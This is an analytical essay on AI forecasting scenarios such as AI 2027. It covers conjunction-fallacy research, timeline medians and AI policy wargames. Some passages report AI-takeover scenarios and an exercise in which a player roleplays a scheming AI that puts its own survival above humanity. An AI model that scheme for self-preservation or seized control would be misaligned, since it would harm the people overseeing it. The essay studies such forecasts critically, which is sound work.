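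Forecasters can also attach probabilities to checkpoints, which *AI 2027* does not do. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra named an easier and a harder task in each of five categories, and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each harder one. Cotra (2026) reports in *Hurtling through 2026* that her separate forecast for METR's time horizon was already clearly too low by March. Ten tasks are too few to measure calibration well, but if AI manages most of the harder ones, Cotra will have reason to expect faster progress, and outsiders will be able to tell how surprising the result is given her forecasts.

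In the August grading of *AI 2027*, the speedup of AI research was one of the items furthest behind the scenario. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that it was five months ahead. AI improved in between, but much of the reversal must come from using a different estimate of the speedup. The forecasters still can't measure it well enough to say whether it is ahead of the scenario or behind.

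## What experiments show about detail and belief

Readers decide how much of a scenario to believe as they read it, though no one can check its dated predictions until those dates have passed. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as told, but psychologists have found that detail often makes people think the story is more likely.

### Ten steps at 80%

Under the conjunction rule, two events together can't be more probable than either of them alone. Every day on which it rains and the train is late is also a day on which the train is late. To get the probability of both, multiply the probability of one by the probability of the other given that the first has happened:

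P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If each step in a ten-step scenario has an 80% chance of following from the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each one likely, though the whole scenario would fail about nine times in ten. Even at 95% per step, the chance that all ten happen is only about 60%.

The ending can be more probable than the story, because other paths may lead to it. If the same ending still happens one time in five when the chain breaks, its probability is 0.107 + 0.893 × 0.2, or about 29%. Showing that a story is improbable therefore does not show that its ending is improbable.

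### The forecasters in Istanbul

The best-known experiments on detail and belief are by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

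The second group's average was more than three times the first group's, although its event was a special case of the other. The forecasters made the same mistake about oil, and 245 Canadian students made it about a flood:

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet relations suspended | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
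| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

(These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating the average.)

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil effect was smaller because anyone who imagines a collapse in oil use already thinks of high prices. Adding a cause makes an event seem more likely mainly when readers would not have thought of that cause themselves. They found something similar with motives. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. Only 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the statement added that he killed the employee to stop them talking to the police.

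People are also more likely to judge two events together as more probable than one alone when the events seem linked. Asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the figure fell to 29%. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred. That probability is higher than the probability of the effect alone, and it raises their estimate for the two together.

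A scenario writer supplies causes and motives that the reader had not considered, as DeWeerd's rule against unexplained leaps requires. Tversky and Kahneman compared such additions to the "corroborative details" that a character in *The Mikado* uses to support an unconvincing story.

The Istanbul result can be read more charitably. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The people who read about Poland may have given higher estimates because they learned of a route to a crisis that the others had overlooked. The two averages still can't both be right, but the lower one may have been further from the truth. Defenders of scenarios likewise hope that a story will show readers a danger they had missed.

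That reading doesn't work when people see both statements together. In the most famous version, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about social justice, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Expertise in the subject didn't help much. When physicians ranked a patient's likely symptoms, an average of 91% ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

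### Frequencies and the meaning of "probable"

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins has some sympathy for this approach but much less for Gigerenzer's wish to discredit the original findings.

Tversky and Kahneman's own data support part of Gigerenzer's argument. When they asked what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave a higher figure for the combination. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fit each description, 25% did. The error rate fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

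It is harder to ask about a single event this way, because 1983 happened only once. But a reader could imagine a hundred worlds that resemble ours in 2025, then ask in how many AI escapes human control and in how many it does so after China has stolen an American model. The second group of worlds is then obviously part of the first. The simulations behind *AI 2027* count runs in much the same way, which protects their results from this mistake but not from wrong assumptions.

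People may also take "probable" to mean something like "plausible" or "worth saying". Tversky and Kahneman took this possibility seriously. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation is more useful than a forecast of 3% to 12%, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. A respondent trying to be informative might therefore prefer the detailed answer about Linda.

But the mistake persisted when they dropped the word. They offered students $25 if the sequence of colours each student bet on came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. About 65% of those who played for real money chose a sequence that matched another option except for an extra green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did. Misunderstanding probably explains some of the answers about Linda, but it can't explain those bets.

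Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the rates of 85% and 91% do not measure how often people reason this way in ordinary life. They thought scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or set limits on its probability, but they warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

### Imagining and unpacking

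Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result of the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning, although Carroll had given them no new evidence about either candidate. He proposed that people judge an event's likelihood by how easily it comes to mind, and that imagining it makes it come to mind more easily later.

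The effect can extend to what people do. In a later experiment, homeowners who had imagined themselves enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they got the chance.

Listing the ways an event could happen also tends to make it seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" cover the same deaths, but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler called this unpacking. Spelling out the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely.

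Idson, Krantz and colleagues later complicated the theory in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, which found that people's estimates for the parts of a whole can add up to less than 100% as well as more. So detail doesn't always inflate belief, and an experiment about causes of death can't show how much a particular AI scenario would inflate it.

The AI Futures Project's supplement on AI goals is an unpacked list. The project's forecasters wrote out a set of hypotheses because they couldn't decide what goals an advanced AI would have. Most of the hypotheses describe ways training could go wrong, so a reader who has gone through them will probably think misaligned AI more likely than one who has only seen the term. An equally detailed list of ways training could go right should have the opposite effect. To resist both effects, a reader can write down a probability before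 looking at either list.

### Scenario exercises with experts

Planners often use several scenarios to reduce overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, quoted by Econlib (2006), describes consultants who urge clients to "stretch their conceptions of the possible" and then build a full story for each future. Tetlock tried the technique on political experts as part of a twenty-year study of their forecasts, published in 2005.

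LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book of the same name, reports that imagining a scenario made experts think it more likely. The effect was larger for experts than for well-informed amateurs, and larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. More detail also strengthened the effect. Experts who worked through several alternatives could end up with probabilities that added up to far more than 100%.

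Suppose an expert gives three possible futures probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. After writing a story about each, the expert raises them to 65%, 45% and 30%, which add up to 140%. Scaling these back to 100% gives about 46%, 32% and 21%. The expert is now less confident in the most likely future, as the consultants promised. But this is an improvement only if the expert was too confident at first, and the new probabilities depend on how well each story was written.

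Tetlock's limited evidence suggested that scenario exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially among the experts he called foxes. Foxes are open-minded and draw on many ideas, and they normally forecast better than hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything. When Tetlock pointed out that their probabilities didn't add up, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes kept more of what they had imagined. Exercises about the past did help people remember their earlier predictions more accurately.

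Tetlock and his colleagues later used scenario training to prepare people for a forecasting tournament. They still taught forecasters to imagine more futures, but also warned them about predicting too much change and giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Filan (2026) asked Lifland why a forecast needed two endings. One reason Lifland gave was that a single ending might make readers think the team was more confident than it was. Tetlock's results suggest that a second story may instead make both endings seem more likely, and every future without a story seem less likely. Readers could check for this effect by giving separate probabilities to the race ending, the slowdown ending and "something else", which should get most of the total even though it is the hardest to picture.

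The authors are at risk too, since they are experts who spent over a year imagining rapid change. The AI Futures Project has published the dates by which its forecasters thought there was an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines roughly as AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. Lifland's date was 2038 when he wrote the first draft of the scenario in early 2024, and 2031 by the time it was published in April 2025. Kokotajlo's date moved later, from 2027 to 2028.

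Lifland attributes his shift partly to better test results and early versions of the timelines model, and partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Writing the story may also have contributed, but the evidence for that is weak, since it comes from two forecasters who moved in opposite directions.

### Eight lottery tickets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, applied the conjunction argument directly to *AI 2027*. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he cited the Linda problem and called the scenario a work of fiction that relies more on narrative technique than on forecasting. To show how unlikely the darker ending was, he supposed that it depended on eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance. The probability of all eight happening would then be 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion.

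Marcus called the 5% generous and said openly that he assumed the developments were independent "for simplicity". But nearly the whole result comes from that assumption. If AI systems become good enough to do most AI research, their makers are more likely to solve the next technical problem, and governments are more likely to take an interest. If the first development keeps its 5% chance and each of the other seven has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is about one in 2,600, ten million times higher than under independence. At 80% for each of the seven, it is about 1%.

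*Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes how anyone can make almost any event look impossible by splitting it into enough stages and giving each a modest probability. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. With even odds at each stage, his chance was less than 2%, but he won the nomination. Estimates for late stages can be too low partly because a candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he looked at the start, which is hard to imagine in advance. People who have read about overconfidence are also reluctant to write down the 90% or 95% that a late stage may deserve.

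Multiplying the probabilities still gives the right answer if each one is the probability of a step given the earlier steps. A defender of *AI 2027* who says that the steps are correlated needs to give readers those probabilities. Correlation also means that the steps can fail together. If AI turned out to be poor at choosing research directions, for example, most of the scenario's events for 2027 would not happen.

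Marcus also moved between two claims. He calculated the chance that every development would arrive on schedule, and argued that if one is late, everything after it moves back. Yet he concluded that the dark ending has essentially no chance of happening *within the next decade*. A development that comes a year late misses the schedule but still falls well within the decade. He doubted, for instance, that AI agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. He may have been right about the year, but anyone who had multiplied by 5% for that step would now have to remove that factor.

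### One story for many futures

Lifland accepts much of the critics' premise. He told Filan that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that vague statements are more likely to be true but less useful. The forecasters wrote what they thought most likely on the points they considered most important, such as whether AI would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved. They then filled in details they knew to be improbable. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the AI acquires in the story.

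On this view, the scenario represents many similar futures. The real future will also be full of details that would have seemed unlikely beforehand, so any one detail being unlikely is no objection to the scenario.

This is a good answer to the one-in-26-billion calculation, but it makes it harder to tell what the forecast claims. If the class includes any future in which AI speeds up AI research and humans lose control, it may be fairly probable, and the theft of Agent-2 and the committee's vote are only illustrations. If the class requires a Chinese theft and a race decided by months, it is much less probable. *AI 2027* doesn't specify which futures belong to the class, so its defenders could later count an outcome that its critics would exclude.

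This matters most for human extinction in the race ending, the scenario's most memorable event. Lifland told Filan that he puts the chance of misaligned AI killing all humans, if it takes over, at less than 50%, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story.

Even a careful reader can overestimate how likely a scenario's writers think its outcome is. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about superintelligence, opens by saying that the AI 2027 team sees "a strong chance" of everyone being effectively dead in six years. That would be 2031, Lifland's median year for AGI at the time. Multiplying an even chance of AGI by then by an even chance that misaligned AI kills everyone gives at most 25%, assuming every AGI is misaligned. Some people would call 25% a strong chance, but it is far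 from what a reader would infer from the story alone.

### The most likely year and the median

The title led to the longest argument. A forecaster's *modal* year is the one they think most likely. Their *median* is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, and spreads the other 50% over the following decades. Their modal year is 2027, but their median is the end of 2029, and they put an 82% chance on the event not happening in 2027.

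The median forecast is later than the most likely date because delays can be much longer than accelerations. *Thoughts on AI 2027* explains that a writer who keeps choosing the most plausible next step commits the planning fallacy, as people do when they schedule a building project on the assumption that nothing will go wrong. This method leaves out surprises such as chip tariffs, terrorist attacks and company bosses who turn out to be criminals. Some surprises would speed AI up, but a war or firm regulation could slow it down by far more. Prediction market forecasts at the time were similarly skewed, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

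Lifland illustrated the problem with arithmetic. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, in any given month it probably won't happen, so a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it. Over thirty months, though, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Lifland thought the team should probably have included more strange events, although critics would then have attacked each one as far-fetched. Kahn and Wiener had faced the same difficulty with their surprise-free projection.

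The team's defence that 2027 was only the modal year is accurate but incomplete. The supplement and footnotes gave the longer medians from the start. But according to Lifland, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, and the team kept the date because changing the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been "a pretty large amount of work". The scenario also describes AI's progress over 2027 as "roughly our median guess". That can refer to the speed of the change rather than its date, but few readers would make the distinction.

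When the AI Futures Project released its new model, several newspapers reported that the forecasters had pushed back their date for the end of humanity. In January 2026 the project objected, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that the newspapers had compared the old modal year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had in fact moved from 2028 to December 2030. Some of the articles also attributed Lifland's numbers on the model's website to Kokotajlo. The project conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

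The MIRI reviewer expected people to look back on the scenario and think it was too fast, because it left out some unlikely event that happened anyway. The reviewer wished the authors had predicted this more visibly.

Lifland admitted to Filan that the name had led many people to focus on the exact year more than the team had expected, but he was pleased that readers had come to think AI could arrive soon. He had wanted a scenario partly because it feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and because more people will read it to the end. Carroll's students show the drawback. If a story can persuade people without new evidence, it will do so whether or not the forecast is right, and putting the median in a footnote does little to offset a year in the title.

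Lifland's report about readers was an impression, but an experiment could measure the effect by adapting the Istanbul design. One group would read the scenario, and another would read the same forecasts and reasons without the story. Both would give their probabilities for superhuman AI by the end of 2027, by 2030 and by 2040. If the first group's average were higher, the difference would show how much the story adds. To find conjunction errors, the experimenters could ask half of each group how likely an AI takeover is, and the other half how likely an AI takeover that follows the theft of an American model is.

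## What tabletop exercises add and cannot show

A scenario writer who works alone decides what every side does, and can easily have an opponent do whatever suits the plot. In a tabletop exercise, other people make those choices, and they want to win. RAND ran such games about foreign policy in the 1950s, and several groups now run them about AI. Players often think of moves that the organisers missed. The games are much weaker as evidence of what governments and companies will do, though people also cite the results for that purpose.

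### RAND's political games

RAND's Social Science Division began developing "political gaming" around 1954. Specialists on a country or region played its government. A written scenario described events between the present and the start of play, so that everyone started from the same facts. The teams announced their moves, and umpires disallowed any that the government being played could not have carried out. A separate role called "Nature" covered events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. RAND staff had also tried a game with numerical scores, but they had to simplify politics so much that they doubted the game's value for judging real strategies.

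Goldhamer and Speier (1959), two members of the division, described three benefits of the games in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*. Players learn about foreign policy, they can test a strategy before a government tries it, and they discover problems that need more research. Goldhamer and Speier didn't list prediction as a benefit. The outcome of a game depends on what the players think their governments would do and on what the umpires allow, so it can't be more reliable than their understanding of politics. Testing strategies has the same limit, because a strategy that beats a RAND specialist playing the Soviet Union will beat the real one only if the specialist has understood the Soviet leaders.

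The method was still a novelty when Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, told the US Army War College that "eyebrows are still raised at the notion of grown men playing such games". Within a few years senior officials were playing, including the Air Force chief Curtis LeMay, who took part in a series of Pentagon games in 1964 about a proposed bombing campaign against North Vietnam. In the games, bombing did not make North Vietnam give in, and the American side was left with a larger war. The real campaign began the following year and went much the same way. This is probably the best result any political game has had, though people remember it, like Ridgway's scenario about Pearl Harbor, because it came true. The government went ahead with the bombing despite the games, so even a good game may achieve little.

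*Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) sets out the main complaints about political games. Critics called free-form games like RAND's unscientific because nobody could repeat them and they produced no tangible findings. Games with rigid rules can be repeated, but players normally can't explore anything the designer left out. Shubik and Brewer proposed a compromise in which one person plays with a computer under partly fixed rules. Around the same time, RAND reviewed the whole field for the Pentagon's research agency, partly to help define common standards.

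In the 1990s RAND developed a format called "The Day After", at first for crises over nuclear proliferation. Players dealt with a crisis set some years ahead and then with its aftermath. Finally they returned to the present and discussed what the government should do to be better prepared.

### Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University developed Intelligence Rising, the longest-running AI game. After a first trial in July 2017, it began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and became a structured game in 2019. CSER, the Cambridge centre that hosts the project, says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that the project is meant to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions.

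Four teams play two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, worded however it likes, and divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances depend on which others. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep their own secret. A facilitator then works out the combined results, often with dice, and tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

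New AI products also create "concerns", such as unemployment, that reduce global stability unless somebody deals with them. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, the facilitator checks whether it is safe, usually by another roll of the dice.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, looked back on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in all, or about four and a half hours each, and most had 8 to 12 players. Several things happened again and again:

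- Teams stole AI models or secret research methods from each other. This was one of the most common events of all.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying radically transformative AI.
- Governments reacted to problems after they appeared. In one example, global stability fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when one did, somebody usually broke it.
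- In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took over its chip factories.
- No team ever held back radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, though facilitators offered the choice in almost every game.

Some of the results that Gruetzemacher and colleagues report come from the rules of their game. They explain that they designed it so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, and this is what they observed in most games. The players could have prevented it and mostly didn't, so the result is still informative, but a designer who expected governments to keep up would have written different rules and probably seen different outcomes. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) therefore goes too far in saying that the project "validates growing alarm" about a reckless race.

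The refusal to delay is more interesting because it goes against what many players believed. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to take AI risk very seriously, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. If even these people deploy a system that might be unsafe, competition may well be enough to override good intentions. But the players knew the session would soon end. A team that waits on the last turn gives up its chance to win and gets nothing in return, whereas a real company that waits a month will still exist the month after. A game in which nobody knew which turn was last could help separate the two explanations.

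Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that three facilitators of Intelligence Rising wrote down what they remembered and then grouped their answers with the help of a fourth researcher. Written records existed for 17 of the 43 games. The three had helped design the game, ran it, shared lessons along the way and then wrote the paper, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also consider it primarily a teaching game.

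Some of their conclusions reflect the players more than the world. The teams playing China tended to put safety first and act more predictably than the teams playing the United States. Most players came from Europe or the United States, and the facilitators noticed that these players were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Yet over the years the facilitators became more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states. To the extent that this change came from watching cautious teams play China, it was based on how Europeans and Americans imagine China.

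The facilitators made a similar mistake about American elections. Players portrayed newly elected Republican presidents in very different ways, which suggests that they didn't know what such a president would do. The facilitators instead took the differences as further evidence that political stability in the United States is critical for AI safety.

The game got the pace of AI progress closer to right than its designers expected, though not because of anything the players did. In 2019 the designers made AI advance faster than they thought it would, partly to surprise people. By 2024 they had found, to their chagrin, that the exaggerated pace was closer to reality than their median estimates.

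### The exercises behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*, and it has kept running them. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes taking part in a later one. A dozen people sat around a table, including people playing the president and the president's chief of staff, and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. Each round lasted half an hour and covered a few months, and a member of the *AI 2027* team facilitated.

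Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI. He rolled dice to determine its values and got an AI that would choose its own survival over the good of humanity. He then had to scheme on its behalf, though he admitted that a real superintelligence would have much better plans than his.

The AI in this exercise improves at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, so the exercise can't provide evidence about that pace, however many times people play it. It can only help show what people might do if the forecast is right. The endings are limited as evidence in a similar way because they depend partly on dice. If the facilitator doubled the chance of a dangerous AI, more games would presumably end badly, but those results would provide no evidence about real AI systems.

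It is hard to tell what the games changed in the text of *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project says that running them forced the team to be "much more concrete than in usual discussions" and gave it a better sense of the strategic landscape. It also lists exercises among the sources for *AI 2040*. But no known public record links an event in either story to a particular game.

The plot of *AI 2027* depends on whether a committee keeps using Agent-4, and such a record would show how often players in that position voted to continue. Readers could then see whether informed people find the decision as close as it is in the story, though not how likely a real committee would be to continue. They could also see which results the writers had left out. In Intelligence Rising, the side that is behind often attacks, but in *AI 2027* China launches no such attack in either ending. The writers may have had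 good reasons for leaving it out, or an attack may simply have made the story messier.

The project has since tried changing one of the main characters. In one game the American president was competent and very worried about AI, as in Plan A, and arranged an international pause. China made a counterproposal, but even trading partners such as Brazil wouldn't back it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. The humans won easily. In another game, called "Optimal China", China's leaders rather than the American president were competent and very worried about AI, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and less international influence than the United States, so it had little to offer in return for a pause.

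These two games suggest that a treaty depends more on Washington than on Beijing. But the second game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly and wanted to try again. With only one game of each kind, a single timid player could explain the difference.

Much also depends on the person running the game. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* who had played in an AI Futures exercise wished the simulation could respond accurately to players' creative strategies, instead of relying on what the game master had time to decide on the spot. That exercise lasted more than six hours, and the commenter felt they had learned about as much from a different game that took an hour and a half.

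### RAND's games about the economy

RAND has revived the "Day After" format for artificial general intelligence and, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*, has run hundreds of these games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each scenario is both an acute crisis for the United States and a sign that the world is on the way to a transformative AI. In the standard version, players play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the president's most senior advisers. Someone playing the national security adviser chairs the discussion. The committee interprets the crisis, considers options from its staff and recommends one to the president.

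RAND has used this format for very different problems. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played members of a cabinet.

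*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest set of results so far, from 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. The games used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", with players from government, companies and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. The paper concluded that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. It also lists the capabilities and plans that players thought the country would need if social legitimacy, economic stability and control of the technology all started to fail.

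The players' agreement about jobs doesn't show that AGI will displace workers that fast, because RAND had asked them to respond to an imagined economic crisis in which it did. People who spend hours on a crisis also usually come away worried about it.

The players' comments on the safety nets are more valuable because they concern institutions that exist now. An official who has run an unemployment office knows how many new claims it can handle in a week, and anyone can check that answer against the spring of 2020, when American states fell far behind in processing claims. A good game brings that official together with a bank regulator and an employer, and the three may never have shared what they know.

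Rich Girven, who co-wrote the report, says the series aims for "not prediction but preparedness". He also writes that each run "adds data" to a growing empirical base. Both can be true if the data are about people. When real officials play, RAND can observe how they reason under pressure, which questions they put off, and which legal powers they ask for and find they don't have. These are facts about the government's readiness, whether or not the scenario is likely.

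But in the standard version, all the players sit on the same committee. The crisis comes from the scenario, and no Chinese team or AI player is trying to make it worse. Players can find gaps in their own plans, but they won't find out how an intelligent opponent would exploit those gaps.

### Finding a move that nobody had planned

Thomas Schelling, an economist who ran crisis games in the early 1960s, pointed out that people can't list things that would never occur to them, however imaginative they are. An opponent can think of some of those things. This seems to me the best argument for gaming, and the AI games offer some examples of it.

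In the "Optimal China" game, conventional missiles destroyed many of the world's datacentres, which made Taiwan, the main source of new chips, far more important. As an invented example, if Taiwan adds chips equal to 5% of the world's stock each month, losing one month's output hardly matters. If strikes then destroy 80% of the stock, the same month's output equals 25% of what is left. A country that attacked datacentres elsewhere to protect Taiwan might therefore make Taiwan a more tempting target.

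In the same game, a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company. The AI was designed to follow its written instructions, so it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could change those instructions, which an organisation chart wouldn't have shown.

A player needs to find such a move only once, because anyone can then check the reasoning without trusting the game. The arithmetic about Taiwan is correct even if every player was wrong about China. Failing to find a move proves much less. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that their rules concentrated on companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while start-ups produced the most innovative systems. Players who could not play as OpenAI would not have discovered what it might do.

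### Why counting the endings doesn't work

A long series of games doesn't give real-world probabilities, because the games aren't a random sample of how real companies would behave. No team held back in 43 games of Intelligence Rising. If the games were such a sample, we could be 95% confident that the chance of one holding back is below about 7%, because at 7% or more, 43 games without a single case would happen less than one time in twenty.

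But the Intelligence Rising games aren't a random sample. The same few facilitators ran them under nearly the same rules, mostly for people who had already thought about AI risk. The players weren't company directors answering to shareholders, and a bad result in the game had no real consequences for them. Running more games like these would give a more precise estimate of what happens in Intelligence Rising, but it wouldn't reduce any error that comes from the rules or the choice of players.

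AI players could soon make it practical to run thousands of games. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) covers a NATO wargame about the Arctic that tested whether an AI could usefully play the adversary. The organisers wanted an alternative to human experts, who are often unavailable, have their own biases and can't play on a large scale. An AI can play the same crisis repeatedly and might well find useful moves that the experts missed. But how often each outcome occurred would reflect the AI's behaviour rather than a real adversary's, and the public text it was trained on probably includes much of what Western analysts think about Russia and China, including their scenarios.

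Repeated games are more useful for comparisons. An organiser could assign similar groups at random to two versions of a game that differ in one rule, such as whether each side can inspect the other's datacentres. If the groups with inspections kept their agreements much more often, the rule would be the likely reason, at least for players like these. "Optimal China" and its American counterpart were a step towards this design, but a reliable comparison would need many more groups.

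Gruetzemacher and colleagues also want other teams to build AI games and compare the lessons. That would help most if the new designers disagreed with the old ones. Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, wrote the rules for a game and recruited economists and hospital managers to play it. If those players also ended up in a race that no one would leave, the result would be much harder to attribute to the first game's designers.

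## Working backward from a wanted future

A planner can choose the ending first and ask what would have to happen to reach it. Players in a tabletop exercise instead start in the present and find out where their choices lead. Kahn's analysts already had the option of working backward in 1963, and energy researchers later turned it into a method called backcasting. *AI 2040* also aims at a future its authors want, though they wrote most of it forward from the present.

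### Two paths for American energy

In the mid-1970s American energy policy rested on forecasts of demand. Planners assumed that energy use had to grow with the economy, projected that growth forward, and worked out how many mines and power stations they would need to meet it. In *Energy Strategy*, the physicist Amory Lovins (1976) calculated that recent projections implied 450 to 800 nuclear reactors by 2000 (the country actually had about 100), along with 500 to 800 huge coal-fired power stations and 1,000 to 1,600 new coal mines.

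Lovins argued that building all this would reduce the demand it was supposed to meet. In the 1960s, supplying customers with the equivalent of one more barrel of oil a day took an investment of a few thousand dollars in 1976 money, but with a new coal-fired power station it took about $150,000. Utilities would have to raise prices to pay for the stations, and customers would then use less electricity, leaving the utilities with large debts and spare capacity. As late as 1972, federal forecasts ignored the effect of prices on demand. They also ignored conservation, although saving a barrel a day generally cost less than $8,000.

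Demand therefore depended partly on policy, so a forecast that took demand as given hid a policy choice. Lovins set out two paths for the next fifty years. The "hard path" continued recent policy, with ever more large power stations. The "soft path" combined efficient energy use with small-scale renewable sources, and used fossil fuels only during the transition. He thought the country had to choose soon, because commitments to the hard path could rule out the soft one.

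Years later, Lovins recalled in Trellis that by autumn 1976 nobody had offered a coherent alternative to business as usual. Many energy experts disliked the one he proposed. *Soft vs hard energy paths* collects ten critical essays, including "The Road Not Taken--and Wisely So".

RMI (2012), the institute Lovins co-founded, reported that the United States was using half the energy it would have used at 1975 levels of efficiency, which closely matched his soft-path graph. The graph was less accurate about where that energy would come from, because the country still relied on fossil fuels. The match on efficiency doesn't show that the plan worked, because the country never adopted all of it and the oil shock of 1979 gave people another reason to save energy.

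### From the target back to the present

The Canadian researcher John Robinson gave the method its name in *Energy backcasting* (1982), crediting Lovins's "backwards-looking analysis". He later recommended it for questions 20 to 100 years ahead. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, subtitled the article "A recipe for people who hate to predict". According to Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, his procedure had six steps:

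1. Decide what the study is for.
2. Set goals, constraints and targets.
3. Describe the present system.
4. List the outside factors that the plan can't control.
5. Work out scenarios that lead to the target.
6. Assess their effects.

Robinson wanted to know "how desirable futures can be attained", and made no claim about how likely they were. Geurs and van Wee explain that the analyst works backward from the end point to find out whether it is physically possible and which policies would be needed to reach it. The method suits problems where the present trend is the problem. Mander et al. (2008), who used it to plan deep cuts in British carbon emissions, point out that climate change requires society to move away from its long-term trends.

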